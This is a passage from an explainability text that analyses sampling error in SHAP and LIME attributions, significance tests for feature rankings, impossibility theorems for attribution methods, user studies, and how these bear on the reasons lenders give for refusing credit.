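Främling repeated each explanation 50 times. One model was the sum 0.4x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.2x₃ + 0.1x₄, and in the explained instance every feature had its average value, so all four exact Shapley values were 0. The signs of the Shapley and LIME estimates changed at random from run to run.

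Främling also explained a prediction from the Adult census data that a person had an 86% chance of earning more than $50,000 a year. The Shapley estimates, averaged over the 50 runs, were 0.272 for marital status, 0.224 for education, 0.125 for occupation, 0.117 for age and 0.107 for relationship. He plots the spread across runs and describes it as considerable for both Shapley values and LIME, whereas contextual importance hardly varied. He gives figures for the spread only for global importance, which he averaged over 500 people and reports as 12.8% ± 0.4 for occupation and 12.2% ± 0.5 for age. If these margins are standard deviations and the two scores vary independently, the order would reverse in about one run in six. The margins also include variation in who was sampled, because each repetition used a new random selection of people.

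The largest reordering in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* occurred on Give Me Some Credit, a data set of 45,000 borrowers with ten features. For each instance, the researchers ran Kernel SHAP five times on the same neural network, with 100 random reference rows per run. The feature with the largest average attribution came first in only 70.2% of the runs, and the top feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs. The budget of 1,024 subsets was enough to cover every subset of ten features, so the choice of reference rows probably caused most of the variation. The attributions changed little between runs, but many were close enough for small changes to reorder them. On German Credit and a smaller diabetes data set, the leading feature came first in 96% to 97% of the runs.

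### How many draws separate two features

Suppose the estimated attributions are 0.12 for an applicant's debt and 0.10 for age, and single draws have a standard deviation of 0.3 for both. With m independent draws per feature, each estimate has a standard error of 0.3/√m. The difference between the two estimates has a larger standard error, 0.3 × √(2/m), because both vary.

With 100 draws per feature, this is 0.042, twice the gap of 0.02. For the gap to reach 1.96 standard errors, the analyst needs

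$$m=\left(\frac{1.96}{0.02}\right)^2\left(0.3^2+0.3^2\right)\approx 1{,}729$$

draws per feature. Half the gap needs four times as many, about 6,900. If the exact gap is 0.02 or 0.01, a single run puts the two features in the wrong order with these probabilities:

| Draws per feature | Standard error of the gap | Exact gap 0.02 | Exact gap 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.042 | 32% | 41% |
| 400 | 0.021 | 17% | 32% |
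| 1,729 | 0.010 | 2.5% | 16% |
| 6,915 | 0.005 | below 0.01% | 2.5% |

With 1,729 draws per feature and an exact gap of 0.02, the estimated gap will fall below 0.02 and miss the threshold in half of all runs. An 80% chance of reaching the threshold takes about 3,500 draws per feature. If a method uses the same draws for both features, their errors may be correlated, and the required number can be higher or lower.

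### Testing ranks from the top down

An analyst with 20 features usually wants to know whether the top-ranked feature really has the largest attribution. There are 190 pairs of features, and one pair may show a large gap by chance. A standard fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% error rate equally among the pairs. This raises the required gap from 1.96 to about 3.65 standard errors, so detecting a gap of the same size takes about 3.5 times as many draws.

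Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, avoid this correction. They compare the top feature with each of the others, calculating how surprising its lead would be if the two had equal exact attributions, given that the top feature came first. They verify the top feature only if it passes every comparison, so a single failure prevents a false claim. The comparison with the runner-up is usually the hardest to pass, and the test at the 5% level then requires a gap of 1.96 standard errors, as in the example above. The comparison with a lower-ranked feature can be harder if that feature's estimate varies much more.

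To verify an order, the analyst first tests the highest-ranked feature against all the others. If it passes, the analyst tests the second feature against all those below it, and so on until one fails. To verify a top-K set, the analyst chooses K in advance and tests each of the K highest-ranked features against every feature outside the set, ignoring the order within it.

Suppose the estimates are 0.30 for income, 0.12 for debt, 0.10 for age and 0.02 for region. With 400 draws per feature and the same standard deviation of 0.3, a gap must be at least 0.042 to pass. Income's estimate is 0.18 above debt's, so income is verified as first. Debt's estimate is only 0.02 above age's, so the top-down test stops after one rank. The top-three set still passes because its lowest estimate, age's, is 0.08 above region's. The analyst can report that income matters most and that debt and age come next in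 an unknown order.

Both tests limit the chance of making any false claim to the chosen level if the estimates are unbiased, roughly normally distributed and independent, with known variances. Kernel SHAP's estimates are not fully independent because it uses the same subsets for all features.

Goldwasser and Hooker checked the tests on neural networks they had trained on five data sets with 12 to 30 features. For 30 instances from each data set, they ran ordering-based sampling and Kernel SHAP 50 times each. At the 5% level, no instance had a false claim in more than 4% of its runs. They treated the most common ranking in the 50 runs as the correct one, but to argue that this is safe, they assumed the error rate that the experiment was meant to check. The Adult data has 12 features and therefore 4,096 subsets, so it would have been practical to compare the results with a ranking computed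 from all the subsets.

For more than 25% of the German Credit instances, Goldwasser and Hooker's tests could not verify even the top feature at the 5% level. The data set had 20 features, and the budget was the SHAP software's default of 2,088 subsets, with ten reference rows for each. The median instance had one verified rank, and none had more than six. The 25% applies to that network, data set and budget, and a larger budget would verify the top feature for more instances.

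When a test fails, the sample can't settle the order, but the order may still be correct. Suppose a feature has one close rival and ranks first in 96% of runs. The exact gap between the two is then about 1.75 standard errors, so the test would fail to confirm the top feature in more than half of runs.

### Stopping when the result looks significant

An analyst who keeps adding draws and retesting until the test passes is more likely to report a false difference between two features. If their exact attributions are equal, a single test at the 5% level yields a false difference 5% of the time. The estimated gap fluctuates as draws accumulate, so each additional test is another chance for it to exceed the threshold. The chance of a false difference rises to about 14% with five evenly spaced tests and about 19% with ten. With no limit on the number of tests, a false difference is certain to appear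 eventually.

Goldwasser and Hooker offer two algorithms for analysts who want to keep sampling. The first adapts the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945. After each batch of draws, it compares how well the data fit two assumptions: that the leader's exact lead equals the observed one, and that there is no lead. With their settings and a 5% error rate, the data must fit the first assumption at least 16 times as well as the second. When the runner-up is the closest rival, this requires a gap of about 2.63 standard errors. Separating debt from age would then take about 3,100 draws per feature instead of 1,729.

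Goldwasser and Hooker claim too much when they describe this test as valid after any number of draws. Wald's guarantee is for two hypotheses that the analyst specifies before sampling, but here the first hypothesis comes from the data. The rule therefore amounts to a fixed threshold, which even two equally important features would eventually cross. In the experiments, the algorithm ran the test after every 1,000 samples and stopped at 50,000, so it tested at most 50 times.

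The second algorithm, StableSHAP, starts with 100 draws per feature. If a pair of features fails the test, it discards their draws and takes a new sample of the size it estimates they need. The second test uses only the new draws, but it still adds another chance of error. For two equally important features, two independent tests at the 5% level produce a false result almost 10% of the time.

Neither algorithm exceeded its permitted error rate in the experiments. With limits of 10% and 20%, StableSHAP's highest observed error rates were exactly 10% and 20%, and the sequential test's never exceeded 8%. However, Goldwasser and Hooker included only instances for which an algorithm verified the ranks in at least 90% of runs, which probably excluded many near-ties, where errors are most likely. At the 10% level, the sequential test verified which features were in the top five on all five data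 sets, but it verified their order too rarely for Goldwasser and Hooker to report an error rate for any data set.

### Statements that a sample can support

Each of the four estimates from the loan example uses 400 draws and has a 95% interval of about ±0.03. This is precise enough to support some statements about their ranking but not others.

| Statement | Result after 400 draws | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
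| Income has the largest attribution | It leads debt by 8.5 standard errors | Yes |
| Debt has a positive attribution | The interval is 0.09 to 0.15 | Yes |
| Region's attribution is smaller than 0.05 in size | The interval is −0.01 to 0.049 | Yes |
| Region's attribution is exactly 0 | The interval contains 0 and many other values | No |
| Debt and age have equal attributions | The difference is between −0.02 and 0.06 | No |
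| Debt has a larger attribution than age | The gap is 0.9 standard errors | No |

More draws could settle the last statement if the two attributions differ. They could not prove that an attribution is exactly 0 or that two are equal, because the interval narrows but always contains other values. Proving either would require full enumeration or an argument from the model's structure, as with sampled completions of a fixed subset. A sample can only show that the attribution, or the difference, is too small to matter for a given purpose.

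### Repeatable results

Software generates random draws from a formula whose starting number is called the seed. The same seed produces the same draws, and so the same attributions. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) recommends controlling LIME's sampling, for example by fixing the seed, but adds that ideally the explanation would hardly depend on the sample.

Fixing the seed repeats the first run's sampling error in every later run. If debt's exact attribution is larger than age's by 0.02, about 32% of seeds put age first after 100 draws per feature. An analyst who uses one of these seeds will get the same wrong order every time. An analyst can also try several seeds and keep one that gives the preferred order. With five seeds to try, the chance that at least one puts age first is 85%.

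Repeating the calculation with several random seeds shows how much of a difference could be due to sampling. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), which studies how explanations change when numerical features are grouped into ranges, uses such reruns to measure the noise in SHAP and LIME. Repeated valuations can also vary for reasons other than the random orderings. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (Jia and Pei, 2026) studies payments to data providers who share a new random sample of records each time, and separates the variation between those samples from the error due to a limited number of orderings.

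A method can also give repeatable results without a fixed seed and still be inaccurate. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, replacing the reference rows with k-means centres made SHAP results much more stable. But on Give Me Some Credit, the k-means attributions were roughly three to eight times as far from those based on the full training data as the attributions from 100 random rows. For a decision tree, the top three features differed from the full-data result by more than the paper's threshold in 89% of comparisons with k-means and 6% with random rows. The k-means centres define a different value function, so a user who wants attributions for the full data gets stable attributions for that function instead.

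### Error that more draws do not remove

*SHAPLEY CONTEXT PRUNING* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound that separates these two kinds of error. The method shortens the text a language model reads before answering a question. It ranks the sentences by Shapley value and keeps the highest-ranked ones. The sentences serve as the features, and v(S) is how useful a set S of sentences is for answering the question. A sentence outside S is left out, so the method needs no reference values.

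Measuring the true usefulness v\* of every set would take too many runs of the language model, so a small neural network estimates it instead. Suppose both functions always lie between 0 and B, and the network's estimate v̂(S) is never more than ε away from v\*(S). With m random orderings of n sentences, the following holds for all sentences at once with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

$$\big|\hat\phi_i-\phi_i(v^*)\big|\;\le\;B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2n/\delta)}{m}}+2\varepsilon$$

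The first term limits the sampling error, and the second limits the error from using the network in place of the true value function. For ten sentences, B = 1, ε = 0.05 and 95% confidence, the terms are:

| Orderings | Sampling error, at most | Value-function error, at most | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.490 | 0.100 | 0.590 |
| 5,000 | 0.049 | 0.100 | 0.149 |
| 500,000 | 0.005 | 0.100 | 0.105 |

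More orderings bring the estimate closer to the exact Shapley value of the network's function v̂, but they do not change v̂. If the network's estimate is 0.05 too high whenever a sentence is present and 0.05 too low whenever it is absent, every marginal contribution of that sentence is 0.10 too high, and averaging over orderings cannot cancel the error.

This worst-case bound is too loose to distinguish most sentences with the method's default of 50 orderings, although the method performed well on several ranking benchmarks. The value of ε is also unknown in practice. Chen, Hou and colleagues train the network only to rank useful sentences above distracting ones, so its outputs need not be close to the true values.

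They also prove a guarantee for the top-K set, but only if the exact attributions on either side of the cut differ by more than 4ε. One sentence's attribution may be estimated 2ε too low and the other's 2ε too high, which could reverse their order if the gap were smaller. With ε = 0.05, the gap must exceed 0.20. For a gap of 0.30, the guarantee takes about 4,800 orderings, and this number grows without limit as the gap approaches 0.20.

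The same reasoning applies to conditional filling, where the analyst has to estimate the distribution of the missing features. If the resulting v(S) may be wrong by up to 0.05, the analyst cannot use this guarantee to confirm that debt (0.12) ranks above age (0.10), even after a million draws.

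## What attributions without sampling error still do not show, from 2022

An attribution without either kind of error is the exact Shapley value of a known value function. It can still mislead anyone who wants to know what would happen if a feature changed, even when the model has only one feature.

Let f(x) = 4x(1 − x), with reference values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average output is 0.667. With one feature there are no subsets to average over, so the Shapley value is the output minus this average. For x = 0.7, the output is 0.84 and the attribution is +0.173. Raising x to 0.8 lowers the output to 0.64, although a user might take the plus sign to mean that a higher x would raise it.

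| x | Output | Attribution | Change in output if x rises by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.840 | 0.173 | +0.120 |
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.333 | −0.040 |
| 0.7 | 0.840 | 0.173 | −0.200 |
| 0.79 | 0.664 | −0.003 | −0.272 |

Each attribution correctly compares the output with the average, but it contains no information about the slope. The attribution is the same at 0.3 and 0.7, although increasing x raises the output at 0.3 and lowers it at 0.7. The largest attribution is at the top of the curve, where small changes in x hardly affect the output. At 0.79 the attribution is almost 0, yet increasing x lowers the output more than in any other row.

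### Different behaviour, same attribution

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that the problem is not limited to unusual curves. Their theorems apply to every attribution method with two properties:

- Completeness: another name for the efficiency axiom, by which the attributions sum to the output minus its average.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature receives the attribution that its own function would receive alone.

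Shapley values with independent filling have both properties. So do integrated gradients, which add up the effects of many small steps along a straight line from a reference point to the instance. Conditional filling violates linearity because it can give credit to a feature that the model does not use. But the two kinds of filling agree when there is only one feature, so both mislead users in the quadratic example.

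The theorems also require a rich enough class of models. For any behaviour the user might ask about near x, the class must contain models that behave that way near x and continue in a few straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks with ReLU units, which compute functions made of straight pieces, meet this condition, but linear models do not. Finally, some reference values must lie outside the range the user asks about, though one training row outside it is enough.

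Under these conditions, a model's behaviour far from the instance can produce any attribution, whatever the model does nearby. Suppose the user asks about x between 0.6 and 0.8, a range that contains a fifth of the reference values. Across this range, one model's output rises linearly by 0.2 and another's falls linearly by 0.2, and both return 0.84 at x = 0.7. If both models have the same average output A over the other four fifths, the attribution at x = 0.7 is 0.8 × (0.84 − A) for both.

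| Average output outside the range (A) | Attribution, rising model | Attribution, falling model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.624 | 0.173 | 0.173 |
| 0.84 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.94 | −0.08 | −0.08 |

Bilodeau and colleagues express the user's question as a test between two hypotheses, for example that the output rises with the feature near x and that it falls. The user looks at the attributions and rejects the first hypothesis with some probability h. Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Both are measured on the least favourable model. If a rising and a falling model have the same attributions, h is the same for both, so specificity is at most 1 − h and sensitivity is at most h. Therefore

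$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1$$

A coin flip reaches the same total, with 0.5 for each, and so does always giving the same answer. Knowing the prediction and the average output would not help the user, because a rising and a falling model in the same row of the table have the same values for both.

The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every model in the class. It does not prove that users are wrong half the time about the models people train, because such matched pairs could be rare in practice.

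### Recourse and spurious features

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two common tasks. The first is recourse, which means finding a change that would get a person a better decision. In its simplest form, the user only has to know whether the model's output is higher on average just above the feature's current value or just below it. The second is identifying spurious features, which the model should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. For this, the user has to know whether the output stays constant when the feature rises slightly. For both tasks, a rich class contains models that have equal attributions but opposite correct answers.

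Bilodeau and colleagues also cite a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials, in which researchers concluded that rules with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the measured survival outcome. The proof covers continuous features, and they say that it extends to discrete features with more than a few values, but an eligibility rule has only two values, applied or not applied. Inferring no effect from a Shapley value near zero is still unsafe for such features. In the two-feature function of Létoffé and colleagues, x₁ has a Shapley value of 0 at (1,1), but changing it moves the output from 1 to 3/2.

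Restricting the class to simple models does not always help. Bilodeau and colleagues consider f(x) = axⁿ − x at x = 1, where a is drawn from the standard normal distribution. They state that the sign of a complete and linear attribution differs from the sign of the slope for at least a quarter of these models if the average of xⁿ over the reference values is between 1/2 and 1.

This condition is not sufficient. For n = 2, the slope at x = 1 is 2a − 1. With the two reference values −0.8 and 0.8, the attribution is 0.36a − 1, and its sign differs from the slope's when a is between 0.5 and 2.78, which is true of 31% of the models. With 0.8 as the only reference value, the attribution is 0.36a − 0.2, and the signs differ only when a is between 0.5 and 0.56, which is true of 2% of the models. The average of x² is 0.64 in both cases. The minimum of a quarter holds if the reference values average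 0.

Bilodeau and colleagues then tested ten trained networks for each of five tabular and three image data sets. To find the correct answers for an instance, they moved one feature to 20 values within 10% of its range in either direction and kept the others fixed. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to the level of guessing in almost all cases. On tabular data, some local methods did much better, including the gradient (the model's slope at the instance) and a version of LIME that samples only near the instance. On images, all methods did about as well as guessing.

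This experiment estimated SHAP values from 500 subsets and 100 reference rows, so sampling error may have contributed to the poor results. The theorem and the quadratic example show that removing this error would not guarantee better answers.

### Asking the model directly

Computing the correct answers in the experiment took 20 model runs per feature, while one SHAP explanation took up to 50,000 for all features together. A one-feature curve queries the model directly in the same way, and in the quadratic example a single extra run at x = 0.8 shows the drop.

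To guarantee that no change goes unnoticed between the tested values, the user needs a limit on how fast the output can change. Suppose it changes by at most L per unit of the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues describe a test for a spurious feature that runs the model at n random values within a range of width δ. It never reports a change where there is none, and it detects a change of at least ε with a probability of

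$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

For L = 1, a range of 5% and an output change of 1%, each run has a 40% chance of finding the change, so five runs find it 92% of the time. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For ten features, such as the ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90%, because a random input must fall in the right part of the range for all ten features at once. The probability of that is 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 9,500.

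They acknowledge that this test may be inefficient for models with more structure. Also, only people who can run the model can use it.

### Do explanations help people answer the question?

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, tested whether explanations help users decide if a model's output would increase when one feature rises and the others stay constant. Each question was about a different model with two features. The models were boosted trees, and each learned from 5,000 points on a surface of the form

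$$y=\pm\big[(x_1-a)^2-(x_2-b)^2\big]+30$$

with a and b drawn at random between 10 and 15 and the sign chosen by a coin flip. The question was always about x₂. Using a new surface for every question prevented anyone from memorizing where a particular model rises.

The researchers first trained a program to answer questions from the feature values, the prediction and an explanation. They then recruited 80 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and assigned 20 to each type of explanation. Participants practised on 15 questions with feedback, then answered another 15 without it. One group received explanations from a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature.

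| Explanation | Program, 4 training questions | Program, 1,000 training questions | People (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 92.9% | 99.7% | 69.4% ± 12.4 |
| SHAP | 56.3% | 64.9% | 41.4% ± 6.1 |
| GAM | 56.0% | 63.5% | 45.7% ± 7.2 |
| None | 52.1% | 60.3% | 48.6% ± 5.6 |

Participants who used LIME did significantly better than those in any other group, and the other three groups did not differ significantly. Many but not all participants learned to use LIME, which explains its wide interval. The interval for SHAP is entirely below 50%, but with only 20 people in the group, this is weak evidence that SHAP did harm.

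The shape of the surfaces accounts for much of the gap. For a fixed x₁, the output follows a parabola in x₂, as in the quadratic example. The exact Shapley value of x₂ is the height of this parabola minus its average, so it is the same at equal distances on either side of b. It usually shows whether the curve has a peak or a trough, but not which side of b the instance is on. A local fit estimates the slope, which is what the question is about. The test therefore suited LIME, and the size of its lead may not carry over to less regular models.

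SHAP was more useful in another test, which asked people whether the training data contained an error. The researchers had replaced the ages of 10% of the adults earning over $50,000 with the average age, 38. Participants saw explanations for 1,000 rows in one plot. They answered correctly 67.4% of the time with SHAP, 64.4% with GAM, 48.0% with LIME and 40.7% with predictions alone.

### Reasons for refusing credit

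Applicants who are refused a loan usually cannot run the lender's model. US law entitles them to a notice with the principal reasons, and lenders usually give no more than four. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes two ways to choose these reasons, both suggested by the official commentary on the rule. The lender can list the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for those who only just passed.

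If the total score is a sum of separate factor scores, these differences are Shapley values with two different sets of reference rows, so the notice has the same gap as the quadratic example. The notice also need not state whether a value was too high or too low, since the commentary allows "length of residence" as a reason instead of "too short a period of residence". Barocas and colleagues point out that a model might give higher scores to people who have been in their job for two to four years than to those with five or more. An applicant who reads "length of employment" would not know whether to stay in their job or leave it.

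Recipients may also assume that they can change one feature and leave the rest alone. In one of Barocas and colleagues' examples, an applicant would get the loan with $5,000 more income or six more months in the current job. If the model simply adds the two effects, one month in the job counts as much as about $833 of income. An applicant who leaves after two years for a better-paid job loses 24 months, equivalent to $20,000, so the new job must pay $25,000 more. Waiting three months for a raise of $2,500 would also be enough. The lender's statement about $5,000 is true of the model, but both of these actions change time in the job as well as income.

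Another mistake is to treat the sizes of the gaps as comparable. A year of employment might be equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in another's. For an applicant who is $8,000 and one year below average, the larger gap would be income at the first lender and length of employment at the second. Attributions avoid this problem because they are all in units of the model's output. But equal attributions do not mean that the applicant could change both features with equal effort, or change either at all.

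The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require creditors to give reasons for adverse actions. According to Cooley's *CFPB Mandates Additional Specificity in Adverse Action Communications Based on AI* (2023), the reasons must be specific and accurately describe factors that the creditor actually considered or scored. Conditional filling is therefore risky, since it can assign importance to factors the creditor did not use.

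The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied the standard to AI in September 2023 in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03*, under which creditors may not rely on the regulation's sample checklist if its reasons are inaccurate. The circular's web page now shows only an archive notice that gives no reason, so it is unclear whether the circular still reflects the bureau's position. Steptoe's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance on Immigrant Fair Lending* reports that the bureau withdrew a number of guidance documents in May 2025, many of them on the Act or Regulation B, and a statement on immigration status in January 2026. The January withdrawal made no substantive change to either law, according to Cooley's *CFPB and DOJ Withdraw 2023 Statement on ECOA and Noncitizen Borrowers*, nor does archiving a circular change the regulation.

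### Useful simplification or deception?

Some critics conclude that simple explanations of complex models are bound to be wrong. The philosopher Fleisher replied in 2022 that science also relies on deliberate distortions, known as idealizations. The ideal gas law falsely treats gas particles as if they did not interact, yet it helps people understand why a balloon expands when it warms up.

In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) summarizes the argument that feature-importance methods, like such idealizations, simplify, indicate which factors make a difference, and focus on the pattern behind one decision. LIME's short linear formula does not match the model's computation, but a loan applicant may still learn from it that high debt was the main obstacle.

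This defence is weakest where it moves from what a method aims to do to what it achieves. Leaving out a feature helps only if the feature makes little difference. Physicists know that particle interactions hardly matter at low pressure and high temperature, and they can add correction terms to check. Someone with a single LIME explanation usually has no such information about where the approximation holds. In the quadratic example, an attribution near 0 marks x as unimportant at a point where the output falls steeply.

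Sullivan accepts that idealizations can be valuable but argues that LIME and SHAP have not earned the name. Her example of a failed one is a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution, which assumed that nitrogen from roads spreads only 5 km while nitrogen from farms travels much further. This saved computation but put too much of the blame on farms. To separate good idealizations from bad ones, she proposes three possible rules:

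- Mapping: the explanation model gives the same output as the original model for every input.
- Elimination: removing the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant leaves the decision unchanged.
- Probability: one of the other two rules holds with a probability above a chosen threshold.

On the first rule, she cites a comparison in which the best method agreed with the original model in almost 85% of cases and LIME often did worse. But this rule is very strict, since even the ideal gas law breaks it at high pressure. LIME is designed to be accurate only near one instance, and Shapley values are not meant to reproduce the outputs for other inputs, as the Kernel SHAP regression's poor fit to the Boolean rule showed.

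The elimination rule is closer to what users want to know, but Sullivan knew of no experiment that tested it. She relied on indirect evidence, such as classifiers that researchers had designed to make LIME and SHAP miss the most important feature. This is the weakest step in her argument, because a classifier built to fool these methods shows that they can fail but not how often they do.

Methods that fix a subset of features provide a more direct test. An abductive explanation satisfies the elimination rule by definition, and the precision of an Anchors rule measures how often the decision stays the same. Exact Shapley values can fail the test, as they do for Létoffé and colleagues' function.

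Sullivan's rule also does not define what removing a feature means. Suppose the analyst ignores attributions below 0.1 when explaining the removal company's decision about the man who lifts well, so that his sex, with an attribution of 0.05, counts as irrelevant. The decision never changes if the analyst replaces his sex with that of accepted applicants, who are all men, but it changes in one case out of ten if the replacements come from the whole pool.
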